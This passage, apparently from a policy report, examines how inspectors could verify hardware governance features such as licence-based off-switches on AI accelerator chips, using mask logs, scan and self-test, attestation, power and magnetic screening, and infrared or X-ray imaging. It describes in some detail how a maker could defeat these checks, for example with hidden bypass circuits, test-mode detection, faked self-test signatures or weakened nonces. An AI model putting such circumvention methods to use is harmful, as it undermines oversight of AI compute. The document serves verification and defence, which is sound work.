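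To catch this, the inspector needs a record of which mask printed each layer of each lot. If every mask prints once on each wafer, 667 lots and 81 layers give about 54,000 entries. The inspector would check that:

- every lot has all 81 exposures, each from a registered mask;
- every mask has an inspection record from before its first use and after each pellicle change;
- the number of wafers in the log agrees with the number that entered and left the factory.

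If the log had not been falsified, it would show 14 exposures from unregistered masks across the seven altered lots. It would also record which mask set printed each lot, so the inspector could make sure that a later sample of chips covers all four sets.

Factories already have most of the systems needed to track which masks print which wafers. SEMI describes factory software that tracks lots, process recipes and wafer carrier movements in real time, and scanners normally read a barcode on each mask. But the foundry runs these systems, and a dishonest foundry could put a registered mask's barcode on an altered mask. The inspector would therefore need independent evidence, such as numbered seals on the mask containers, cameras in the mask store, and a reader outside the foundry's control at each scanner. This evidence would prove which masks printed the declared wafers, as long as the seals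 and readers remained secure, but collecting it would require a continuous presence in one of the most closely guarded parts of the factory.

The chips might also carry evidence of the mask that printed them. *Mask Fingerprint Using Mask Sensitive Circuit* (Leobandung and Wu, 2022), an IBM patent application, describes a method that uses memory cells, each of which settles at 0 or 1 when the power comes on. The two halves of a cell should be identical, but tiny differences in size push some cells towards the same value every time. The method selects cells that start in the same state more than 80% of the time and checks under a microscope that their dimensions explain this. A later chip passes if more than 75% of its selected cells match.

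With 100 selected cells, a chip whose start-up values were unrelated to the fingerprint would pass about once in ten million tries. A second mask written from the same data would be harder to detect. Some of the size differences come from neighbouring shapes in the layout, which are the same in every copy of the mask, so the two fingerprints could be similar. The method as described also depends on the size of transistor gates, so it could miss a swapped wiring mask.

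Other patents cover more of the process. *ML-enabled assured microelectronics manufacturing* (Jacob, Damoulakis et al., 2021) proposes building three-dimensional images from the factory's own measurements during production and comparing them with images built from the design file, to catch swapped or added masks. *Advanced Wafer Security Method Including Pattern and Wafer Verifications* (Austin, Boye et al., 2020) proposes checking both the pattern and the identity of the wafer during processing. A patent does not have to report error rates, so an inspector would want trials before relying on any of these methods.

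Even a perfect mask log would not include a layer printed without a mask. Multibeam's *Security Lithography* describes machines that draw patterns directly on the wafer with electron beams. These machines are too slow and expensive for volume production, but a state that wanted to change one wiring layer on 167 wafers might accept those drawbacks.

### Changes that leave the masks untouched

Mask checks can't catch every way of defeating the feature. For example, the foundry could change the doping, the atoms it implants in the silicon to control how transistors conduct. Dorschel and colleagues note earlier research showing that changes to doping or other process steps can alter a circuit without leaving an obvious trace in images. Masks determine where the atoms go, so changing the doping of only a few transistors would normally require an altered mask, which the inspector could catch. A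 mask check can't detect a change in the dose, which is set in the process recipe. But a different dose would affect every transistor that the mask exposes, so it would be hard to disable a licence module this way without damaging the cores, unless the module contained a type of transistor that the cores don't use.

Swapping the die at packaging or switching the feature off with a fuse is simpler, and the masks would be correct in both cases.

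| Alteration | Checking the masks | Examining finished chips |
|---|---|---|
| Wire missing on a registered mask | Finds it for every chip the mask prints | Finds it in any affected chip, if the examination covers that wire |
| Two unregistered wiring masks used for seven lots | Finds it only through a reliable log | Finds it only if the sample includes one of those lots |
| Standard cell replaced by one that looks similar | Finds it if the inspector compares every layer | May miss it in microscope images |
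| Changed doping dose | Misses it | Electrical tests may find it |
| Different die in the package | Misses it | Finds it if the inspector examines that package |
| Fuse that switches the feature off | Misses it | Electrical tests can find it |

### When mask checks can replace chip inspection

For a careless maker, checking the data and masks once could replace imaging the finished chips. Such a maker has no reason to order a secret mask, and a layout mistake would show up in the mask data. The inspector would still need to test the finished chips electrically to find wrong fuse settings. For a cost-cutting maker, the inspector would also need a mask log, although the maker could use an unregistered mask only with help from the mask shop and the foundry, and each would be taking a legal risk for another firm's benefit.

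Inspectors might not get access even in these cases. Most leading AI chips come from Taiwan, so an American inspector would need cooperation from both the Taiwanese government and TSMC. The Chip Security Act, as drafted in June 2026, would not require TSMC to cooperate.

Against a state-backed maker, mask checks reduce the work of inspecting chips but not the number that must be sampled. They can catch an alteration on one of the four registered sets, but that would affect a quarter of the chips, so a random sample of ten would include at least one of them with 94% probability anyway. The checks miss the seven lots printed with unregistered masks, which make up about 1% of the run, so the inspector needs as large a sample as before to find them. The checks do make each chip easier to examine, because if inspectors watch one lot from the first mask to the last, chips from it can serve as golden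 chips for faster comparisons.

Checking masks and tape-out data could replace chip inspection only if inspectors also kept custody of every mask, accounted for every wafer, monitored the process recipes and followed the dies into their packages. Few states would allow a rival to do all that. Masks and mask data expose the complete design and the foundry's correction methods. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) similarly objects that inspecting chip-making machines would probably be technically harder, more disruptive and possibly more revealing than inspecting the chips soon after production. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a less intrusive option in which inspectors evaluate the design and then confirm that a few randomly selected chips match it. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues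 (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, conclude that no single technique gives enough protection, and suggest that neutral third parties carry out several layers of checks, with the strictest reserved for the most critical chips.

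## Electrical tests that every chip can take

An electrical test can find a wrong fuse setting, which changes how the finished chip behaves but doesn't appear on any mask. Electrical testing is the only detailed check that is practical for every unit. Imaging the transistors destroys the chip, whereas an electrical test takes seconds or minutes and leaves it fit for sale. If one lot of 1,500 chips in the illustrative run has a wrong fuse setting, a random sample of 100 would include none of them 86% of the time, but testing every chip would find all 1,500.

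The manufacturer has to test every chip anyway, because many dies come off the wafer with defects. *Logic BIST* (Li, Carlsson and colleagues, 2015) reports that as few as 30% of dies work in bad cases, and that tester time costs 3 to 5 cents a second. At that rate, an extra minute per chip would cost $1.80 to $3, or about $2 million to $3 million for the whole run. The rate for accelerators is probably higher now, because the tester has to supply their power and remove the heat. Semiconductor Engineering's *AI Accelerators Usher In New Era For IC Test* puts that power at 300 to 2,000 watts. Even at ten times the 2015 rate, the extra minute would cost $18 to $30, which is small next to the tens of thousands of dollars an accelerator sells for.

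Tester capacity may be harder to find than money, since a million minutes is nearly two years on one machine. According to Tom's Hardware's *Blackwell GPU reportedly takes 3x to 4x longer to test than Hopper*, newer Nvidia chips already need far more tester time than the previous generation, so manufacturers are likely to resist adding more test time.

### How the factory tests a chip

Accelerators go through a probe test on the wafer, a final test of the package, and then a system-level test. The first two are largely structural, meaning they check whether individual gates and wires respond correctly, without running a program. Software generates their input patterns and expected responses from the netlist. The system-level test runs real software on the chip in an environment similar to the one it will work in.

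The difficulty is reaching those gates. A chip stores its working state in flip-flops, which hold one bit each, and no pin connects directly to most of them. A scan chain solves this by joining the flip-flops in a line. A scan test of the licence gate would go like this:

1. The tester switches the chip to test mode, which disconnects the flip-flops from their normal inputs and links each to the next.
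2. It pushes in a pattern, one bit per clock tick, until the flip-flops feeding the gate hold "signature valid" = 0, "in date" = 1 and "start request" = 1.
3. It switches back to normal mode for one tick. The gate computes its output, which should be 0, and another flip-flop stores it.
4. It returns to test mode and pushes the stored bits out for comparison, while the next pattern goes in behind them.

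Testers usually reach the chain through the JTAG port, defined in IEEE's *Standard for Test Access Port and Boundary-Scan Architecture* (2013), known as IEEE 1149.1. *High-Level Approaches to Hardware Security* (Pearce, Karri and Tan, 2022) lists the port's five pins: a clock, a mode selector, a reset, data in and data out. The tester loads an instruction that selects a test circuit, loads any data the circuit needs, lets the test run and then shifts the result out.

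A large chip also contains many embedded instruments, such as temperature sensors, counters and self-test engines. IEEE's *Standard for Access and Control of Instrumentation Embedded within a Semiconductor Device* (2014), or IEEE 1687, covers the network that connects them to the pins. It includes one language for describing the network and another for operating the instruments. A manufacturer could use these languages to register machine-readable directions to the licence module's self-test without disclosing the layout. IEEE lists both standards as inactive, the first since March 2024 and the second since March 2025, because neither was revised within ten years. Working groups are preparing new versions, so a law that cites the standards should name the edition.

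One serial line is too slow for testing an accelerator with thousands of identical cores. In Semiconductor Engineering's *AI Accelerator Testing Depends On DFT Innovations*, Daniel Simoncelli of the tester maker Advantest describes sending the test patterns once over a faster connection and letting the chip distribute them to its cores. The chip can also compare the responses internally and output only the result. This saves time in a factory, but an inspector checking the governance feature should have the tester read out the raw responses instead of relying on the chip's own comparison.

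### What fault coverage measures

Engineers judge a set of test patterns by its fault coverage, the percentage of faults on a list that the patterns would detect. The simplest list supposes that each wire in turn is stuck at 0 or stuck at 1. Other lists cover signals that arrive too late. The licence gate's five wires give ten stuck-at faults, and four patterns catch them all:

| Signature valid | In date | Start request | Expected "run" | Faults caught for the first time | Coverage so far |
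|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Any of the five wires stuck at 0 | 50% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | "Signature valid", "licence OK" or "run" stuck at 1 | 80% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | "In date" stuck at 1 | 90% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | "Start request" stuck at 1 | 100% |

A factory that tested only with valid licences would reach only 50%. It would also miss every fault that lets the cores run without a licence, and these faults matter most to the inspector.

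But a chip can reach 100% coverage and still contain added circuitry. Suppose somebody adds an OR gate that also switches "run" on whenever a hidden 64-bit register holds a secret number. All four patterns still give the expected output, as would all eight combinations of the three inputs. The coverage figure stays at 100% because the software takes its list of faults from the registered netlist, which has no OR gate.

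### Built-in self-test

With built-in self-test, the chip generates its own test patterns. A small circuit called a linear-feedback shift register produces a long, random-looking but repeatable sequence of bits, which goes through the scan chains. A second circuit compresses all the responses into a short number called a signature, often 32 bits long. This signature is a kind of checksum, unrelated to the cryptographic signature on a licence. If it matches the one simulation predicted, the block passes.

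Li and colleagues report that 20,000 such patterns detected about 96% of stuck-at faults on an eight-core version of the Leon3 processor. Adding 160 calculated patterns raised this to 99%, the level that production testing typically requires. Coverage on some other designs was only 65% to 80%.

A licence module is likely to need calculated patterns too. In a circuit that checks whether two 128-bit numbers match, random inputs would produce a match about once in 3 × 10^38 tries, so the self-test has to supply inputs that match.

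### Testing the governance feature

An inspector could start by running the licence module's self-test on every chip and comparing each signature with the registered one. A match supports the claims that the circuit is present and that all the chips are alike. It provides little evidence about whether the cores depend on the module, because the self-test may cover only the module.

Using scan tests, the inspector can also set the module to "no licence" and read the flip-flops that receive its output beside each group of cores. All of them should show "off". This result supports the claim that the chip cannot run without the module, at least along the registered connections. The inspector can also check the length of the scan chain. If the registered chain has 10,000 flip-flops, a marker bit should come out after exactly 10,000 clock ticks, and a different count means that somebody has changed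 the chain. A Trojan's designer would presumably leave any added flip-flops out of the chain, so the count would not reveal them.

The most direct test is to let a licence expire. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a security block that suits this well. The block holds a usage allowance that starts at zero when the power comes on, rises when a valid licence arrives, and falls by one with each operation. At zero, the block stops the part of the chip it controls. Each licence is valid only for a nonce, a random number that the block has just generated. The test could run as follows:

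1. Start the chip without a licence and ask it to compute. Nothing should run.
2. Read the nonce, return a licence for 1,000 operations, and check that the block stops after the thousandth.
3. Send the same licence again, then a new one with a single bit changed. The block should reject both.
4. Load a fresh licence and restart the chip. The allowance should be back at zero.

This licence counts operations, so it runs out in well under a second. A licence with a calendar date would be harder to test, because the tester would have to move the chip's clock forward, and a smuggler could use the same control to move it back. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that also cover a set amount of work, after which the chip may slow down instead of stopping. If it slows down, the inspector would have to measure its speed.

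An expiry test supports the claim that the feature works as specified, and it supports the claim of dependence more strongly than a scan test does, because the chip is in its normal mode. But when the feature has many parts, a chip can pass the test with most of them bypassed. Petrie would put thousands of security blocks on each chip, and estimates that even 10,000 would take up only about 0.5% of an H100. Any one block can spoil a computation, so a chip with 9,999 of its 10,000 blocks bypassed would still stop without a licence, and its owner would have only one block left to defeat. To test them all, the inspector would have to license every block except one, see whether the chip fails, and repeat this for each block, which would take 100 seconds at 10 milliseconds a run. Reading every block's output through the scan chain is much quicker, so it makes sense to do that on every chip and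 run the longer test on only a few.

### Attestation as evidence

The inspector can also ask the chip for a signed attestation. When the chip starts, code in its permanent memory computes a hash of the firmware before the firmware runs. The inspector sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs that number together with the hash, using a private key that no other chip should have. The inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with that of the registered firmware. Caliptra, the open root of trust for data-centre chips published by the CHIPS Alliance consortium, works similarly. The consortium specifies signed reports that depend on randomness unique to each chip.

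Attestation is the only one of these tests that identifies the firmware, so it supports the firmware part of "works as specified". It also helps to show that units are alike, because each chip reports its own identity and the hash of the firmware it started with. For location verification, it directly tests part of the feature, since a chip needs the key and the signing circuit to reply correctly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that Nvidia's H100 already has both secure hardware that could support location attestation and counters that could support a usage meter.

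An attestation is weak evidence that a licence module is present. It proves that something holding the key signed the message, but not that the arithmetic cores are wired to the circuit that signed it. The manufacturer issues the certificate, and if it also loaded the key, it could have put a copy of the key in a different chip. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, add that auditors may find it harder to confirm what firmware does on a proprietary chip than on a processor built for auditing. They also describe a physical attack in which a precisely timed voltage drop makes the chip accept unsigned firmware. Rival states face the more basic problem of chips whose designers and manufacturers the verifier doesn't trust, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists among the unsolved problems of on-chip verification.

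### How an altered chip can still pass

All these tests examine a chip's answers, and an altered chip can give correct ones. It might contain a complete, working licence module and a second path that starts the cores without it. The chip could use the module only when it detected test mode, or only until it had run for a certain number of hours, and use the second path the rest of the time. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly turned on full emission controls only during laboratory tests. None of the four kinds of test provides much evidence that nothing has been added to disable the feature.

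A self-test signature is even easier to fake. The test patterns never change, so neither does the correct signature, and a chip with no working module could store the 32 bits and return them on request. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes this kind of Trojan, which uses extra circuitry to supply the expected answers.

The usual figure for the reliability of self-test, which assumes random errors, can be misleadingly reassuring here. The chip compresses millions of responses into one short number, called a signature, and a faulty block occasionally produces the correct signature by accident, which engineers call aliasing. For a signature of *k* bits, the probability is about 2^−*k*, or 1 in 4.3 billion at 32 bits. Even if all 1,000,000 chips in the run had random faults in the module, the expected number to pass by accident would be about 0.0002.

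That calculation assumes that the fault is unrelated to the signature. Someone who alters a chip deliberately can simulate different changes until one gives the right signature. Dubrova, Näslund and colleagues (2015), in *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST*, estimate that this takes 2^(*k*−1) simulations on average, or about 2.1 billion for a 32-bit signature, which is quite practical. In their small example with a 4-bit signature and eight test patterns, holding one flip-flop permanently at 0 makes the running signature wrong after each of the first seven patterns. After the eighth, the altered circuit has the same signature as the good one, 0101, and passes.

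Dubrova and colleagues were responding to an attack that other researchers had published two years earlier on a hardware random number generator. The generator combined a 128-bit seed with a 128-bit key. By changing the doping of a few transistors, an attacker could fix the whole key and all but 32 bits of the seed. The output still looked random and passed the standard statistical tests, but it had only about 4.3 billion possible values. The attacker could also choose values for the fixed bits that produced the correct self-test signature.

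The same alteration would seriously weaken a licence module that relied on random nonces. Petrie considers a million chips, each with 1,000 security blocks that each need two licences a day. Over five years, they would use about 3.65 trillion licences. With 128-bit nonces, the chance that a new nonce matches an old licence is negligible. If every block had the same 32-bit weakness, each possible nonce would come up about 850 times on average, and anyone with a large enough collection of old licences could run chips without requesting new ones. An expiry test would probably not reveal this, because an inspector who tried a few thousand nonces would be unlikely to see one repeat.

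### Making answers harder to fake

One remedy is for the inspector to choose the patterns at test time. Dubrova and colleagues propose two methods. In one, someone other than the manufacturer programs a key into the chip after fabrication, and the self-test patterns depend on that key. In the other, a remote server sends new starting values for every test and simulates the module to get the expected signature. A stored 32-bit answer would then be right only once in 4.3 billion tries, and a Trojan's designer could no longer search for a change that matches a known signature. The inspector needs the module's netlist to run the simulation, which is another reason to base the module on a published design.

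Fresh test patterns don't catch the added OR gate, because the registered circuit beside it still works correctly. To catch it, the inspector has to make the test hard to tell from ordinary use. Expiry tests should run ordinary AI workloads on ordinary circuit boards, and some should use chips bought on the open market. A chip built to cheat then has fewer ways to detect a test, though a trigger that waits for a secret number or a distant date would still not fire during the test.

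Who runs the tester also matters, because the packager or the manufacturer's usual test house could easily edit a log. An independent test house, paid by the inspector and using its own equipment, could repeat the tests on randomly chosen chips and compare the results with the manufacturer's. Few independent firms may be able to do this, because accelerators need specialised sockets, power supplies and cooling.

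Physical checks can limit how much extra circuitry a chip has room for. Huang suggests pairing self-test with infrared imaging through the back of the die, which can't show single gates in modern chips but can reveal larger additions. The self-test would mix data from the chip's normal operation into its signature, so a circuit that faked the answer would have to keep track of the same data. The more data the test includes, the larger that circuit must be, until it is big enough to see. This works against a chip that fakes its answers, but an OR gate and a 64-bit register could still be too small to notice.

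Checks can also continue after the chip leaves the factory. *TPAD* (Wu, Ganesan and colleagues, 2015) adds circuits that predict a property of each block's output and raise an alarm when the actual output disagrees. These run while the chip is working, so they can catch a Trojan that stays inactive until after the factory test. The owner programs part of the checking logic after fabrication so that the foundry can't design around it. For specialised circuits such as a data compressor, the method added as little as 7.4% to the area and detected 99.998% of Trojans inserted without detailed knowledge of the design. For general processors it more than doubled the area, which would be too much for a whole accelerator but acceptable for a feature that takes up 0.5% of the die. The method assumes that the original code contains no Trojans and that a trusted party assembles the system. Both assumptions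 might be false if the maker is state-backed.

### Why test ports are locked

The scan chain that lets an inspector run these tests would also let a smuggler defeat the feature by setting "licence OK" to 1. Pearce and colleagues show that scan access can also leak a cryptographic key, even when the flip-flops that hold the key are not on the chain. Designers therefore close the port before shipment by leaving its pins unconnected, blowing fuses or requiring a password. None of these measures fully protects against someone who has the chip and enough time.

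A permanently closed port would stop the inspector from repeating the scan tests on a chip found in a data centre. Authenticated test access is a compromise in which the chip sends a random challenge, the tester signs it with a private key, and the chip opens the port only if the signature is valid. CHIPS Alliance includes such an unlock procedure for production chips in Caliptra's hardware specification. OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* describes a series of chip states, with test functions available only in some. One locked state protects chips while they travel between factories, and a chip in normal service needs a secret token to restore its test functions.

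If only the manufacturer holds the key that unlocks the test port, the inspector needs its permission for every test. If only the inspector holds it, the manufacturer and its customers have to trust the inspector not to misuse it. Requiring signatures from both the manufacturer and the inspector would address both problems. The port could also erase the customer's data before opening, and then give access only to the governance feature's test circuits. IEEE 1687 makes this restriction easier to arrange. Giving each batch of chips its own key would limit the damage from a stolen key, as Petrie recommends for licence keys.

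### When the inspector should test

Testing on the wafer finds design mistakes before anyone pays for packaging, but somebody could still put a different die under the lid. Testing after the port is locked covers the chip as customers will receive it, but without scan access. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* sets out an order in which the tester unlocks the blank chip through JTAG, runs tests, programs fuses that include the unlocking tokens, and then tests again. An inspector could fit into a similar sequence at final test:

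1. With the package sealed and the port open, run the scan tests and the self-test with fresh patterns.
2. Watch the manufacturer blow the remaining fuses, then read them back and compare them with the registered settings.
3. After the port locks, confirm that it rejects a tester without the right key.
4. Run the expiry test and request an attestation, and record the chip's identity with the results.

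All four steps should take place in one session, with the chip kept in its socket. Otherwise the chip that passes the scan tests might not be the one that receives the identity. If a package contains several dies, the inspector also needs a test route to each die. A separate standard, IEEE 1838, defines such routes for stacked dies.

The expiry test and the attestation don't require an open port, so an inspector can repeat them years later in a data centre. The chip's identity links each new result to the factory record. If a chip that passed at final test now runs without a licence, the inspector knows which unit to take apart.

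## Screening chips without destroying them

A hidden circuit that passes every electrical test still takes up space on the die, draws current and slows the wires it connects to. An inspector can measure these effects from outside the chip. Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, propose such measurements as a middle tier between functional tests and destructive analysis, which takes days to weeks per device and is practical only for small samples. Screening can help an inspector decide which chips to take apart.

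### Fingerprinting by power, delay and emissions

Side channels are physical effects of a chip's operation, such as its power use, the delay along its wires and the electromagnetic field around it. They became known as a way to steal cryptographic keys, but an inspector can use the same measurements as a fingerprint:

1. Put the chip on a standard test board and fix its temperature, supply voltage and clock speed.
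2. Give it the same inputs as every other chip and record its power, delay or emissions. Repeat this many times and average the recordings to reduce random noise.
3. Correct for overall differences, since some chips use slightly more power than others whatever they are doing.
4. Compare the result with the range for golden chips or, if there are none, for the rest of the batch.
5. Set aside any chip that falls outside a chosen limit.

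To measure delay, the tester speeds up the clock until a signal arrives too late and the output is wrong. An extra gate attached to a wire delays the signal slightly, even while the added circuit is inactive.

The limit in step 5 determines the number of false alarms. If measurements of clean chips follow a normal distribution and the limit is three standard deviations on either side of the average, about 0.27% of clean chips will fall outside it. In the illustrative run of 1,000,000 accelerators, a single measurement of each chip would produce about 2,700 false alarms.

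### Why small additions disappear

Chips printed from the same masks still differ slightly in their dimensions and doping. These differences, called process variation, change the clock speed each die can reach and the current that leaks through it (*ClusterBench*, 2026). In *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal*, Sinha, Guliani and colleagues (2022) measured the consequences in five computing clusters, the largest of which had 27,648 Nvidia V100 processors. Performance on the same task varied by 8% on average between supposedly identical processors, excluding outliers. At one centre, a few processors drew about 250 watts although their limit was 300. Temperature and automatic power management caused some of this variation, and a laboratory could control both. But clusters with liquid cooling varied as much in performance and power, despite their narrower range of temperatures.

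For a normal distribution, an 8% spread measured in this way means a standard deviation of about 1.5%. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so if power use in a controlled test varies by the same proportion, the standard deviation between chips would be about 10.5 watts. A Trojan of 1,000 transistors would account for one in every 80 million of the chip's transistors. If it were as active as the rest, it would add about 9 microwatts, which is more than a million times smaller than the variation between chips. A Trojan waiting for its trigger would add even less.

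Repeating the measurement doesn't solve this, because averaging removes random errors but not the fixed differences between chips. Dubrova and colleagues wrote in 2015 that side-channel analysis can typically detect a Trojan only if it is no more than three to four orders of magnitude smaller than the design. On an H100, the Trojan would need at least 8 million transistors to be detected.

The inspector can avoid some of the variation by comparing a chip with itself, a technique that *Variability aware Golden Reference Free methodology for Hardware Trojan Detection* calls self-referencing. This suits accelerators, which contain many copies of the same circuit. An H100 has 132 identical processor blocks in use, each drawing about 5 watts. If the blocks on one die also vary by 1.5%, the noise falls to about 80 milliwatts, but the Trojan's 9 microwatts is still roughly 9,000 times smaller. The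 comparison would also miss an alteration made in every block.

### Looking for a block that should be there

A missing licence module is much easier to notice, because the inspector knows how big it should be and how to switch it on. The security blocks that Petrie proposed would take up 0.5% of an H100 and would draw 3.5 watts if they used power in proportion to their area. To check for them, the inspector can stop the cores and measure the chip's power with the module's self-test off and then on. A single reading of the whole chip's power would not be enough, because 3.5 watts is only a third of the noise. If successive readings from one chip vary by 0.1 watts, a rise of 3.5 watts is 35 times as large. Process variation might change the rise by a few per cent, but a chip without the module would show no rise.

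An inspector can also detect a smaller module by switching it on and off repeatedly and averaging the change in power. A module with a million transistors would draw about 9 milliwatts, well below the 0.1-watt error in a single reading, but averaging over 10,000 repetitions would cut the error to about 1 milliwatt, provided the errors are random. The inspector can't do the same for a Trojan without knowing what input would switch it on.

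A rise in power supports the claim that the circuit is present, but a dishonest maker could fake it with a simple circuit that wastes the right amount of power during the self-test. A module disconnected from the cores would also draw its usual current. To check whether the cores depend on the module, the inspector can measure power during the expiry test. When the licence runs out, the chip's power should fall by hundreds of watts. If the chip stops returning answers but its power stays high, the cores are probably still running.

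### Mapping magnetic fields

A total power measurement doesn't show where on the die the current flows. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (2025) lists poor localisation among the main drawbacks of side-channel methods, along with noise and the need for reference chips. An inspector can locate the current by moving a small electromagnetic probe across the die. At a resolution of 60 µm, mapping a 26 by 33 mm die would take about 240,000 positions, though mapping only the area around the governance feature would take far fewer. Thummala and colleagues warn that the results are sensitive to the probe's position, which makes them hard to repeat outside a laboratory.

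In *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans*, Tahghigh and Salmani (2026) test for Trojans without using golden chips. They recorded electromagnetic emissions from encryption circuits carrying four different Trojans, and the recordings with an active Trojan differed clearly from those without one. An inspector would still need the Trojan to activate during the measurement.

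A quantum diamond microscope records magnetic fields across a whole area at once. The operator lays a thin diamond on the die. Near the diamond's surface are defects, each made of a nitrogen atom beside a gap in the crystal. Green laser light makes these defects glow red, and microwaves at certain frequencies dim the glow. A magnetic field shifts those frequencies, so a camera can map the fields produced by currents in the chip by recording the brightness at each frequency.

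Ashok, Turner and colleagues were the first to test this microscope on Trojans, in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022). They used one Artix-7, a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), whose logic can be changed after manufacture. They opened the chip's package, loaded an encryption circuit with and without Trojans from the Trust-Hub collection, and took 80 measurements of each version. Each image covered 3.7 by 3.7 mm, with pixels about 6 µm wide, and needed one to five minutes of averaging.

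Software then grouped the measurements without labels showing which ones contained a Trojan. It classified 87% correctly on average, with 3% false alarms and 2% missed Trojans, and treated 10% as noise. These averages exclude the Trojan with the smallest trigger, 0.5% of the size of the encryption circuit, because the trigger lay outside the microscope's view. The software still detected that Trojan, apparently from changes in the wiring and power supply leading to it. On a set of simpler circuits with Trojans of various sizes, it missed 37% of the Trojan measurements.

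The clean and infected circuits ran on the same reprogrammable chip, which removed process variation from the experiment. Ashok and colleagues say they still need to test the method on several chips. Of the five earlier side-channel studies they list, four used FPGAs and one used a simulation. Three reported accuracy, which ranged from 89% to 100%. Inspectors should expect lower accuracy on separately manufactured accelerators.

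Even an imperfect screen could make destructive analysis more likely to find altered chips. Ashok and colleagues suggest sorting a batch into groups with similar magnetic images and taking apart one chip from each. If the study's error rates held for the illustrative run, in which 10,000 of 1,000,000 accelerators are altered, the screen would flag 9,800 altered chips and 29,700 clean ones. About a quarter of the flagged chips would be altered, compared with 1% of the whole run, so ten flagged chips chosen at random would include at least one altered chip about 94% of the time. In practice, chips might also fall into different groups because they came from different lots.

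Covering a 26 by 33 mm die would take 63 images. One pass would take one to five hours, and measuring each area 80 times would take 84 to 420 hours. The diamond would also be farther from the wiring. On the FPGA, it lay directly above the power wiring, but accelerator dies sit face down in their packages, with the wiring on the far side of the silicon. A full-thickness die is nearly 0.8 mm thick, and at that distance the magnetic image would blur to a resolution of hundreds of micrometres.

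### Seeing through the back of the die

Mounting a die face-down helps infrared imaging. Silicon blocks visible light but is transparent at wavelengths between about 1,000 and 1,100 nm, where ordinary camera sensors can still detect a little light. In Huang's IRIS method, a lamp shines light of about 1,050 nm through the back of the die, and a camera photographs the reflection from the metal closest to the transistors. At 1,000 nm, the silicon and the weak sensor together reduce the signal about a hundredfold, but an exposure of several seconds compensates. Huang built a basic version by removing the infrared filter from a $180 inspection camera.

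The wavelength of the light limits the image's resolution to about 1 µm. At that resolution, an inspector can identify and count large blocks, such as memories and input-output circuits. Huang estimates that an inspector can also determine the size of a memory to within a few rows or columns, even in processes below 10 nm. Individual logic gates are too small to see, though the brightness of an area gives a clue to the type of gates in it.

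Advanced chips have more than 100 million transistors per square millimetre, or about 100 per square micrometre, according to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*. A 1,000-transistor Trojan with its gates packed together would cover a patch about 3 µm across. That patch might slightly change the texture of an infrared image, but a Trojan with its gates spread through gaps in the layout would probably be invisible. Each of Petrie's 10,000 security blocks would be about 20 µm across. Infrared imaging could therefore show whether something of the right size and texture is at every registered position, but not whether its wires reach the cores.

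An infrared image can also back up a self-test, because a chip that fakes its answers needs extra circuitry. Huang estimates that at 28 nm, faking a test that depends on just a few bits of stored data would alter several square micrometres of the chip, enough to change how that area scatters infrared light. Newer processes fit more bits into the same space, so the test would have to depend on more data. The designer might also need to prevent the extra circuitry from being spread thinly across the die.

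Infrared imaging already works on a large, modern graphics processor. *A Kinematically Coupled, Nanometer-Resolution Piezo Focus Stage* (2024), a post on Huang's bunniestudios blog, includes an infrared photograph of Nvidia's AD102, a 5 nm die. Huang's automated machine records 4.75 pixels per micrometre with an 8-megapixel camera. At that scale, an accelerator die would need about 2,300 images. Imaging it would take just over three hours at five seconds per image, though a coarser survey could take minutes.

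The circuits look different depending on the angle of the light, so the inspector has to light every chip the same way. Heavily doped silicon, which Huang found in Intel chips, also seems to scatter enough light to hide the circuits. In 2024 he still listed software for comparing the images with design files as a part the system would need.

An accelerator's cooling hardware covers the back of the die. To photograph the die, an inspector would have to remove the heat sink, any metal lid and the heat-conducting material beneath it, which could damage the chip. Photographing the die would be easier after the packager attaches it to its base but before the lid goes on. After that point, there would be few opportunities to swap the die.

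### Backside power delivery

A change in how foundries build chips may block optical inspection from the back. Conventional chips have all their metal wiring on one side of the transistors, so light from the other side reaches the transistors through bare silicon. With backside power delivery, the foundry thins the wafer from the back and puts the power wiring there, in the light's path. This leaves more room for signal wires on the front. Intel uses backside power delivery in its 18A process, and TSMC has announced it for A16, a process aimed at data-centre chips.

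When a chip's power wiring is on the back, its transistors lie between two stacks of metal. The power side faces the package's base, and a supporting layer of silicon usually covers the signal side. Infrared light passes through that silicon but meets the upper signal wires before it reaches the transistors. An inspector could still compare the pattern of those wires with the registered layout, but would see much less of the memories and logic underneath. A designer might leave openings in the upper metal above the governance feature, though this would leave less wiring space for nearby circuits. H100 and Blackwell accelerators have their power wiring on the front, so this obstacle applies to later generations.

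### X-rays fine enough to show wires

X-rays pass through thin metal and can show a chip's wiring. No available lens focuses them sharply enough to resolve the smallest features, so researchers use ptychography. They move the sample through the beam in small, overlapping steps and record how it scatters the X-rays at each step. A computer then reconstructs the image. Repeating the scan from many angles produces a three-dimensional picture, as in a medical CT scan.

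*High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and Diaz, 2024) describes imaging a commercial chip made with a 7 nm process at a resolution of 4 nm, which allowed the researchers to study its design down to single transistors. But the sample was less than 5 µm wide and had been cut out of the chip with an ion beam. *Instrumentation for high-resolution 3D imaging via X-ray ptychography at the SLS* (Holler, 2026) still cites this result after a major upgrade of the Swiss Light Source, the machine that produced the X-rays.

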